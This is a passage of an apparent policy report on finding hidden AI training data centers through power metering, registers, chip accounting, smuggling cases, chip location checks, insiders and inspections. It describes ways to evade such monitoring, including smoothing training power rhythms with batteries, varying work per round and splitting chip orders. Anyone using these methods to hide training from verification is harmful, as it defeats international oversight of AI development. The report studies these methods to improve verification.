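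The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. It depends on the number format, the chip's voltage, the data and where in memory the data sits. An inspector who cannot see these things has to accept any total that honest work could have produced. An owner can therefore do the reported work as cheaply as possible and spend the savings on unreported work:

hidden operations ≤ (reported operations × (highest − lowest plausible energy per reported operation) + uncertainty about overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

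Suppose the reported work could plausibly use between 1.0 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, and hidden operations can use as little as 0.5. Ignoring overhead, an owner who reports a million operations and does them at 1.0 unit each can use another 500,000 units without exceeding the plausible total, which is enough for a million hidden operations. The hidden work must also fit into the chips' spare time. But if the reported work takes half the day and the hidden work uses a number format that runs twice as fast, the chips can do as many hidden operations in the other half as they could do reported operations in a full day.

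Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of everything the machine could do in the reported format. A real owner might not reach that upper limit, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41 percent. With the most generous help, including being able to rerun the reported work under the same conditions, an inspector could lower the upper limit to about 6 percent. But an inspector with that much access would already be inside a known site, so this method would not help find a hidden project among a thousand buildings.

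### The rhythm of a training run

Second-to-second changes in power use are more revealing. In most large training runs, thousands of chips process their shares of the data at the same time, drawing high power, then exchange results, and their power use drops until the next round begins. A round typically takes about a second. *EasyRider* (2026) says large training clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in fractions of a second. An ordinary cloud data center runs millions of small, unrelated jobs, so its total power use changes slowly, over minutes or hours.

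At least one utility, Dominion in Virginia, has seen such a rhythm on a real grid. A year of its recordings showed power swinging up and down about every 2.5 seconds, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026). Engineers first took this for a stability problem in the grid, then traced it to the cycle of work at data centers. The swings can therefore be detected from outside the building, but Dominion's finding did not test whether anyone can recognize training from them. Dominion also recorded a faster oscillation, almost 15 times a second, that lasted about two hours and came from backup power equipment.

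The best test of recognition so far is a simulation by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026). In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, they modeled a meter on the main supply of a data center that is supposed to be doing inference. Their program cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power swings at each frequency. It then looks for a strong rhythm that persists from piece to piece, allowing for drift because one overheated or faulty chip can slow a whole training run. Simpler programs that look for a fixed rhythm did badly once the rhythm drifted. Their program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of inference recordings.

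Of eight methods for hiding the rhythm, only extreme variation in the amount of work per round was effective. The best version escaped detection in 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but 87 percent of the runs could be detected from a full day of recordings. In a small real training experiment, this method also needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

A battery may be a cheaper way to hide training. If it charges when the chips pause and discharges when they work, the meter records a flat load and the training does not slow down. Owners also have an innocent reason to install one, because swings in power demand can damage the grid. Southern Company, an American utility, now limits these swings to 10 MW at the frequencies typical of training. A smooth load therefore does not rule out training. Kimpson and colleagues point out that an inspector could meter the battery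 itself, because its charging would follow the same rhythm as the training, but this again requires access.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power use of a single Nvidia H200 chip by clamping a probe around its power cables and taking 930 five-second recordings. A program classified the recordings as training, inference or non-AI computing, with 97 percent accuracy on AI models it had not encountered before. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws less power while it updates the model. So power use can distinguish training from serving users, at least for someone who can open the server and attach a probe.

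There is much less evidence on whether it can separate training from heavy industry. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) calls training clusters "unlike any prior industrial facility" because their load changes so fast. But electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap steel, also cause violent swings in load, though less regular ones. Gargiulo and Kulp compared training with other jobs on the same chip, and Kimpson and colleagues compared it with simulated inference, but neither study used recordings from a furnace or a smelter. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that their program detects a rhythm, whatever its cause. Large batches of inference can produce one, and so can a chip's own power controls.

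Splitting a project among several sites could create a different clue, because their power use might rise and fall together. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for this in the once-a-second readings that grid control rooms already collect. The method measures how much of the variation at several substations follows a single shared pattern. That share is about a third for three unrelated sites of similar variability and 100 percent for three perfectly synchronized ones. The method worked on a simulated grid with three data centers. It looks for shared disturbances of 10 to 30 seconds, since one reading a second is too slow to capture the once-a-second rhythm. When Kimpson and colleagues slowed their meter to one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Sites that exchange results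 less often, as some methods for training across long distances allow, would probably also be harder to match.

All of these methods have two problems as ways to find a hidden project. First, the useful recordings belong to the local utility or the site's owner. A state hiding a data center would not hand them over, so a foreign government would have to steal them, and a site off the grid would have no utility records to steal. Second, training is legal and common. Suppose that 1,000 sites include 50 where companies openly train models and one where a state does so secretly. A perfect detector of training runs would flag all 51 without showing which one was secret.

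### What a register would change

States could agree to list their large data centers, much as they declare nuclear facilities to the IAEA. An analyst who found an unlisted data center would then not have to work out what it was for, because its absence from the list would be evidence that the state had broken the agreement. Similarly, the IAEA did not have to prove that Fordow was meant for weapons before saying that Iran should have reported it. But in 2002, Iran had not broken any rule by leaving Natanz unreported.

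A register would also leave analysts fewer sites to examine. Suppose that of the 1,000 sites, owners have registered 979 and left out 20 by mistake, and the remaining one is the hidden project. Analysts would then need to examine only 21 sites. The test from the earlier example would produce one false alarm, and a flagged site would have about a 49 percent chance of being the hidden project, up from 2 percent.

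The gain shrinks quickly if the register has gaps. If it innocently omitted 200 sites, there would be ten false alarms, and the chance would fall to 9 percent. Scher and Thiergart give reasons to expect such gaps. A rule covering every site above, say, 5 MW would include buildings that run classified government networks, which states would be reluctant to let foreigners inspect. There would be hundreds or thousands of sites to check, and most would contain no AI chips, since more than 80 percent of data center power in 2024 went to other work. A project split into small clusters could stay below the limit. They think tracking the chips would be more reliable, though they would also monitor data center construction.

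Commercial secrecy is probably the easier objection to answer. The register could be confidential, and it would not have to name customers or describe their work. An address, an owner and a power capacity would be enough to show whether a building was registered. Military secrecy is harder to address, because a list of important data centers is also a list of targets. An Iranian politician raised the same objection about nuclear sites in 2007.

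The deadline for registering a data center would matter too. The IAEA's old rule, tied to the arrival of nuclear material, let Iran build most of Natanz without reporting it. A rule that applied only when chips arrived would have the same flaw, because the building would already be finished. If operators had to register before construction, analysts would have a reason to question an unlisted site up to two years earlier, while it was still a steel frame.

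A register would do little by itself to reveal a hidden tenant in a listed building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats finding secret data centers and checking known ones as separate tasks. It also suggests making refusal to cooperate itself a violation, so that an owner could not turn inspectors away without consequence. If the owner of a listed site has declared that the site only serves users, and has accepted a meter, the rhythm of a training run would contradict the declaration. Kimpson and colleagues simulated this situation. If the rules also let the site fine-tune models or carry out small training runs, their program would detect those rhythms too, and the rhythm alone would not show how large a run was.

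## Tracing chips and equipment through the supply chain

The owner of a hidden data center can disguise the building, but the chips have to come from one of the few companies that make them. Western intelligence services learned from Iran's purchases that it wanted centrifuges, but not where it would put them. Foreign governments could count AI chips more easily than centrifuge parts, but would have more trouble telling which purchases were suspicious.

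Chips are easier to count because so few companies can make them. Iran got its centrifuge parts from scattered dealers and workshops. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Once Iran had drawings and sample parts, it learned to make every centrifuge component itself, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be too large and complex.

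Suspicious purchases of AI chips are harder to spot than those of centrifuge parts because so many companies buy the chips for ordinary reasons. Centrifuge rotors have so few innocent uses that a single crate can be a cue. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Figures on the data site Voronoi imply that the five main suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, so 100,000 of them was about two days' output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 100,000 would cost roughly $3 billion. An order that size would be startling from an unknown company but normal from a cloud provider.

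A chip order is no better than a centrifuge order at revealing where the equipment will be used. The buyer can be a front company, as Kala-Electric was for Iran, and servers are easy to ship on to another country.

### Counting the chips

Chip accounting means counting the chips companies have produced and subtracting those with a known owner or location. The remaining chips could be in a hidden data center. The IAEA keeps similar accounts of nuclear material, but its inspectors can measure the material, while outside researchers have to estimate the number of chips from company finances.

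Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia has sold by splitting its AI chip revenue among the models on sale and dividing by their estimated prices. If a company earned $30 billion in a quarter from chips that researchers thought cost $30,000 each, they would count a million chips. If the average price was actually $25,000, the company sold 1.2 million, and the count missed 200,000 chips, enough for two clusters of 100,000. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most 90 percent confidence intervals is about twice the lower end.

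The record gets worse after the first sale. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers and resells them. Epoch AI's figures do not account for the time assembly and resale take, and installation can add weeks or months. Assuming a three-month lag, one of Epoch AI's researchers estimated that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. The other 4 million, enough for 40 clusters of 100,000, would have been in transit or awaiting installation. An outsider could not easily tell whether a server had been delayed or diverted.

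Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the chips by combining company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Nobody follows individual chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing this work in July 2026, write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Those figures are actually in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips differs. Epoch AI's ownership data stop at the end of 2025.

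On these figures, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 0.5 percent of the total, and the untraced 4.5 million would fill 45 such clusters. But most of the 4.5 million is probably in ordinary use. About 1.1 million belongs to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts as a single group. The remaining 3.4 million belongs to "Other" owners, including small cloud companies, national laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. Epoch AI notes that one of these cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of active data centers. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that is enough to power about 650,000 H100s, or nearly a fifth of "Other". Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which would still fill ten clusters.

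Companies and governments may know a lot about chips that outside researchers cannot trace. Nvidia and the server companies have customer lists, and governments have export license applications and intelligence reports. Epoch AI relies on the part of the industry's research that analysts publish.

Even so, small mistakes in these accounts are large compared with a hidden cluster. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had inflated its "Other" category by about 1 million H100-equivalents by failing to subtract some of Oracle's chips. The totals are also growing quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all the leading chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. A cluster of 100,000 would then be less than 0.25 percent of the cumulative total, so researchers would have to halve their percentage error to be as likely to notice it as before.

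Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, 78 percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents had a known owner, but the data centers in Epoch AI's database housed only 15 percent. The database's coverage has since risen to 46 percent. Customs records can at least narrow the search to a country. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing capacity shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

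### How smuggled chips came to light

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the best available test of how well procurement intelligence works on AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compiled many of the known cases. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found others in public records (C4ADS 2026). Some of the cases below are allegations that no court has tested.

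| Case | Alleged scale | Period | Made public | Evidence | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black market in China | About 24,000 chips, over $1 billion | April–July 2025 | July 2025 | *Financial Times* investigation | Up to 3 months |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | About 50,000 of 136,000 imported chips missing | 2023–2025 | Late 2025 | Bloomberg's comparison of imports with Nvidia's site inventories | Up to nearly 3 years |
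| Super Micro employees | About 80,000 chips, $2.5 billion | 2024–2025 | March 2026 | US criminal investigation | Up to about 2 years |
| Purchases by Chinese universities and institutes | 56 chips, $1.7 million | July 2025–January 2026 | September 2026 | Chinese government records | 8–14 months |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 50 shipments, $13.4 million | 2023–2025 | September 2026 | Trade data | 9 months to over 3 years |
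| Servers sent from Malaysia to China | About $3 billion | 2024–2025 | September 2026 | Mismatch between the two countries' customs records | 9 months to over 2 years |

The Super Micro case is the most worrying precedent for a hidden data center. Prosecutors accuse three people connected to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, of selling servers to a front company that passed them on. The indictment did not name Super Micro, according to the think tank FDD (2026). Epoch AI estimates the servers' capacity at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, more than the example cluster needs, though perhaps only half of the servers reached China.

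The two-year lag in the table measures how long public disclosure took. The US government knew about the problem earlier, and the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment. In its indictment, the Justice Department said that the front company "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers, a clue similar to a dairy ordering vacuum pumps it doesn't need. Such a clue helps only if someone checks where the goods went, and the defendants allegedly used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector (Choudhury 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*).

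The Megaspeed case came from a similar check. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000. The gap does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of the missing chips may have reached China.

These inventories support the idea that sellers know things outside researchers don't. But some of the people accused of smuggling work for the sellers, and a customer list is less useful if an employee helped to falsify it. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers, which would hold about a thousand chips at the usual eight per server. *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure". *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting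 worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that American officials have also pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers.

In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes a common pattern of legitimate-looking companies, stops in Southeast Asia and relabeled goods.

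The last three cases in the table needed no insider or police investigation. In the Malaysian case, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. Malaysia had already promised to tighten its rules in March 2025, after Washington asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). A mismatch in customs records can reveal a large flow of goods, but it doesn't show who received them. This method also requires at least one of the two countries to keep honest records. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so Chinese customs officers had little reason to hide the imports. A government building a secret data center could leave its own imports out of the statistics.

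Only the records of university purchases identified the final users, who had not hidden their names. In the other cases, the evidence led only as far as a border, a middleman or a market. One Chinese vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A state buying 100,000 chips in such lots would need about 400 orders, each too small to suggest a major project.

Nobody knows how much smuggling these investigations miss. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000. To estimate the total from these cases, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, a figure it bases partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. A second method uses the number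 of Chinese vendors and how much each sells. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is mild support for the estimate at best, since the top of each method's range is about nine or ten times the bottom.

### Location checks built into chips

A chip that could prove its location would fill the biggest gap in these accounts. In one design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer, unless someone extracts the key and uses it to sign replies on a machine nearer the server.

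Such a check can show that a chip is probably not in China, but it cannot give a street address and it fails if the chip is offline. A training run does not need the internet, so the owner of a hidden data center could disconnect it. The missing responses would be a cue, but broken and retired chips don't respond either. If 1 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents stopped responding in a year for innocent reasons, that would be 200,000, twice the size of the hidden cluster. A stricter design, which Koopmanschap and Barten list among the existing proposals, would make chips stop working unless their owner regularly obtained a new license.

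Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require checks on where chips are located. These could be inspections of data centers, statements by companies, or location signals from the chips. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in the bill's success and says Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

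Signals that can catch a smuggler might fail against a government, which has more resources to attack a chip's security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that security features built into chips have unsolved technical problems, that states may not trust the suppliers, and that insecure chips might need replacing.

An international agreement could require more than American law does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose tracking all newly made AI chips and banning any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings. If this worked, no new chips could reach a hidden data center, and governments would have to find only the chips that had gone missing before the agreement began. However, 100,000 of those would be enough for the example cluster.

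### Transformers, turbines and cooling equipment

Chip purchases reveal a good deal about a buyer's purpose but little about the site's location. Deliveries of heavy electrical equipment are more useful for finding the site, though they reveal little about what it is for. A large power transformer can weigh well over a hundred tons. The manufacturer builds it to order, and a special vehicle or rail car carries it to the site, so anyone who learns of the delivery has a good idea of the address. Large gas turbines can be traced in a similar way because few companies make them and buyers often wait years for delivery.

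Transformers and switchgear (equipment that connects and protects electrical circuits) are weak evidence of AI because smelters, chip factories and towns use them too. A state could also order them through its national power company, whose purchases would attract no attention, or buy from domestic manufacturers and leave no export record.

An order for ordinary chillers or air conditioners is weak evidence of a data center, since hospitals and hotels buy them too. An order for liquid cooling equipment is stronger evidence, especially if it includes thousands of the metal plates that carry coolant directly over a processor, because few buyers other than operators of dense computing clusters need that many. But a secret AI project and a commercial one could place the same order. Two large suppliers, Vertiv and Schneider Electric, also sell standard designs for complete small data centers, so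 an order for one may not show what chips the buyer will install.

A combination of purchases would be more useful. If a power company ordered transformers for a remote site and a company with no other business there ordered liquid cooling, an analyst would have a reason to examine satellite images of the site. But the analyst would have to connect two orders from different buyers, and a careful owner would send the cooling equipment to a warehouse first to hide its destination.

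### Chips made in China

Chip accounting works best when a state has to import its chips. A state that makes its own can send them from the factory to a hidden site without a foreign seller, an export license or a customs record. China is the main example, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, made 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would have the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total for that year.

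That share matters a great deal for the race between American and Chinese companies, but much less for hiding a cluster, because a year's output would fill almost nine clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The share could fall to around 1 percent through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, but even 1 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output would fill two such clusters.

Outsiders can still estimate Huawei's production because it depends partly on foreign parts. Epoch AI calculated its 2026 figure by adding up the memory available to Huawei from each source. About a third of the chips (510,000) would use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. As Chinese factories replace foreign suppliers, researchers will lose this way of checking the total.

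Estimates of China's AI computing capacity are already rough. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI computing as a lower bound because the country's infrastructure is opaque. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented capacity abroad, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range is 3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for 30 clusters of 100,000 each.

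China can also buy some chips legally. A US rule from January 2026 allows case-by-case sales of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. Nvidia would know the first buyer of each chip, but the Chinese government could later move the chips elsewhere without telling anyone abroad.

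Counting chips at a Chinese factory would require inspectors, and even they could miss some. Many chips on a silicon wafer have defects, and only the manufacturer knows exactly how many. If 55 of every 100 chips work and the factory reports 50, it can secretly keep one working chip in eleven. At Huawei's 2026 output, that would be about 80,000 H100-equivalents a year.

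## Insiders, intercepted communications and inspections

Even a state that makes its own chips needs people to install them, supply them with power and run programs on them. At Al Kibar, photographs taken inside the building showed that it was a reactor, and at Fordow a British source reportedly revealed what the tunnel was for. A hidden AI project would have many people with comparable knowledge, but most of them would know about only part of the project.

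### Who would know what

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, lists people who could expose an undeclared cluster. They include the researchers who use it, the officials who ordered it, construction crews, guards, suppliers, and finance and legal staff. The table gives estimates of what some of these groups, and others nearby, would learn through their ordinary work.

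| Group | What they would know | Could they tell a secret project from a commercial one? |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers | What the model is for and how many chips it uses | Usually, but they may not know where the chips are |
| Data center operators | The location, the number and type of chips, and when they run | Sometimes, though the tenant may use a false name |
| Cooling and electrical contractors | The location, the power supply and the start-up date | Rarely |
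| Chip resellers | The order, the named buyer and a delivery address | Rarely, since the buyer may be a front company |
| Finance and procurement staff | Who really pays | Often, if they see the whole budget |
| Other tenants in the building | That a neighbor has taken a lot of space and power | Almost never |

A technician who installs liquid cooling for a 100 MW hall knows that the building is meant for dense computing, which a satellite analyst can only infer. The technician would find it much harder to tell whether the project is secret, because commercial data centers also ban phones, use code names and make contractors sign confidentiality agreements. The technician would have to notice something that didn't fit, such as a food company's name on the gate or an invoice paid by the defense ministry. If states had to register their data centers, the address alone would be enough to check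 whether this one had been declared.

An engineer who trains the model, by contrast, knows its purpose but may connect to the chips from another city and never learn where they are. An intelligence service might therefore need both the engineer and a technician at the site, and would have to show that they were describing the same cluster, much as CIA analysts had to match the photographs from Al Kibar to a building. If the engineer remembers that a power failure stopped the training run on March 3, and the technician repaired a transformer that day, they are probably describing the same cluster.

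### What insiders have revealed so far

The clearest case of people exposing a concealed use of AI chips is from December 2025. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people with knowledge of the matter, who said that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was developing its next major model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips. The United States did not allow Nvidia to sell these chips to China.

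The chips had allegedly gone first to data centers in Southeast Asia, where the sale was legal and Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, dealers then took the servers apart, got the parts through customs under false pretenses and had them rebuilt in China. They reportedly used small eight-chip servers, which are easier to move.

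The six people could name the user, the type of chip and the route, none of which a satellite image would show. But "people with knowledge of the matter" could be engineers, smugglers or investigators, so the case does not prove that an insider talked. Nvidia said it had received no tips about "phantom data centers" built to deceive it and called such smuggling "far-fetched", according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled Nvidia Chips*.

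Most AI insiders who have gone public were worried about safety, not hidden chips, but their experience gives an idea of the risks of speaking out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, although this put nearly $2 million in equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes both episodes and argues for stronger laws.

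Someone who reported a hidden data center would often face the same gap, because running one is usually legal. California's SB 53 protects AI safety disclosures, but only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A whistleblower would struggle to show that an unlisted building full of chips met that test.

Federal proposals set a lower bar. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Their version would also protect contractors, who would do much of the electrical and cooling work at a hidden site. Sayidali and colleagues still treated both as proposals in August. A House bill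 from October 2026 would protect people who report wrongdoing at any workplace that the Federal Trade Commission regulates, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026).

These laws could help an engineer who told the US government about a company's secret cluster. American prosecutors would probably treat telling the Chinese government about a secret US government cluster as espionage, and these laws would not help an engineer who did that.

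Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects informants from their own government. Their draft treaty would ban retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that forbids reporting a violation, and offer asylum to informants and their families. The asylum matters most, since a government that is already breaking the treaty is unlikely to respect the ban on retaliation. An American law of 1949 set a precedent by letting the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families.

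### Why they might stay silent

The main reason to expect a leak is the number of people involved. Companies listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, according to a count in the RAND working paper. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers.

If each of 300 people has a 1 percent chance of talking during the project, the chance that at least one of them does is 95 percent. With only 30 people, it falls to 26 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, but vetting, good pay and fear would affect everyone on the project at once. Iran hanged Alireza Akbari for spying, and that one execution would be enough to deter an engineer with a family.

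A small team may be enough for the most sensitive work. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with the computing budget for a leading model. A government could tell this small team the project's purpose and give everyone else a cover story. Syria did something similar at Al Kibar, where technical staff learned little outside their own fields.

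But the fewer people can do the work, the easier it is to notice when they disappear. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. The draft treaty would use this by having inspectors track where leading AI researchers work, and interview some of them.

AI systems already write much of the code at leading companies, and they could shrink the team further. The RAND working paper predicts that even if AI systems did all the engineering, some people would remain, including the project's leaders and the staff who build and maintain the data center. If so, automation would mostly remove witnesses who know the project's purpose, and people who know its location would still be there. It would also leave more written records for an intruder to copy, because AI engineers work from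 instructions and produce code and logs.

The working paper also suggests training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove this behavior from its own systems, but the people who removed it could disclose that.

### Intercepted messages and shared buildings

Intelligence services can also learn about a project without anyone's cooperation, by intercepting its communications or copying its files. Most messages would be encrypted, but the pattern of traffic can still be informative. The coded transmissions from near Al Kibar pointed to North Korea even though the CIA could not read them.

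A training run in one building needs little network traffic with the outside once the training data is there. If a project were split across several sites, they would have to exchange data throughout the run, and each would need its own builders and operators. Splitting a project therefore makes it harder to find by satellite but somewhat easier to find through intercepted communications and leaks.

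Copied files would be the best evidence of a site's purpose, as they may have been at Al Kibar. The schedule that assigns jobs to chips, for example, could show how many chips a training run used and for how long. Persuading others with these files would be difficult. The RAND working paper notes that third parties find intelligence hard to check, and a government that publishes a stolen schedule may reveal how it got it.

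Spies can also gain access through colocation centers, where several companies rent space for their own servers and share the building's power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn that Chinese companies could use these centers to spy on American companies. Short-term contractors often swap servers, and a tenant or technician with regular access could plant a device or replace a part with an altered one. Flaws in shared software can also let one tenant see into another's systems.

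The same weaknesses could expose a secret project that rents space under a false name. But landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are, and other tenants learn very little from seeing locked racks. Shah and Feldman put colocation at more than 90 percent of public data centers but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. A government worried about other tenants could build its own data center, but would then have to hide it from satellites.

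In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify who was using their servers to train AI models, much as banks verify their customers. This would have created a record of users that investigators could consult, but the proposal has effectively been abandoned.

### What remains when the chips are gone

Uranium particles revealed nuclear work at the Kalaye Electric workshop even after Iran had altered the building. But given a few months, an owner could empty a data center, and no similar residue would show what the chips had computed.

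Computing leaves little physical evidence. A chip's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Storage drives keep data much longer, but the owner can remove or shred them. Slight wear on the chips might show that they had run hard for months, but probably not whether they had trained a model or done other heavy work. The finished model is also hard to find, because a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive.

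The building would hold the most durable evidence. At Fordow, mounting pads and pipes were enough to identify the site as an enrichment plant even though it held no centrifuges. An emptied AI hall would still have its transformers, heavy power cables and coolant connections for each rack. Inspectors could use these to estimate how much power the hall could supply and how densely the owner had packed the machines. They could rule out a warehouse, but would have more trouble ruling out a bitcoin mine or an ordinary commercial data center. They also could not tell from the remaining equipment whose model had run there.

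Uranium leaves particles behind even if nobody wants a record, but computing leaves a reliable record only if someone arranges for it in advance. The RAND working paper describes chips that would log traces of their own activity for inspectors to analyze later. Such logs would help only if the chips were still available, and an owner would have a strong reason to destroy them.

A list of chips would last longer. Under the Scher and colleagues draft, each country would register every cluster with a capacity above 16 H100s within 120 days, including serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. If 20,000 registered chips went missing, the register would still show the shortfall years later, even if the owner had cleaned the building thoroughly. It would not show where the chips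 had gone, and it would not reveal missing chips that a government had never registered.

### Inspecting a suspected site

Under the same draft, a country with credible information about a suspected site can ask an executive council for a "challenge inspection". If the council agrees, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another country may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the country that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, who report to the council only information relevant to the treaty.

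Once inside a large data center, inspectors would easily recognize it and could count the chips. The draft suggests checking every aluminum smelter, for example, in case one has been converted into a secret data center. Finding an unregistered cluster above the limit would be enough to prove a violation. Finding out what the chips had been used for would take more work, including interviewing the staff and examining whatever code and logs remained.

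The RAND working paper treats inspections only as a supplement, since someone first has to identify the suspicious site. If the evidence is unclear, it proposes that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the organization or building more closely, and then request more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand that the country switch off some or all of its AI clusters while they investigate. This would stop a violation on declared chips, but a hidden cluster could keep running.

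How fast inspectors must arrive depends on the size of the data center they hope to catch. A hundred thousand chips in eight-chip servers would fill 12,500 servers. At about 130 kilograms each, the servers would weigh some 1,600 tons and need at least 80 large trucks. If a hundred crews worked around the clock and each took 15 minutes per server, removing them all would take about 31 hours. So 24 hours' notice might be short enough for a site this large, if officials searched vehicles at the gate. A cluster of 1,000 chips would fit in one truck, which could leave before the officials got there.

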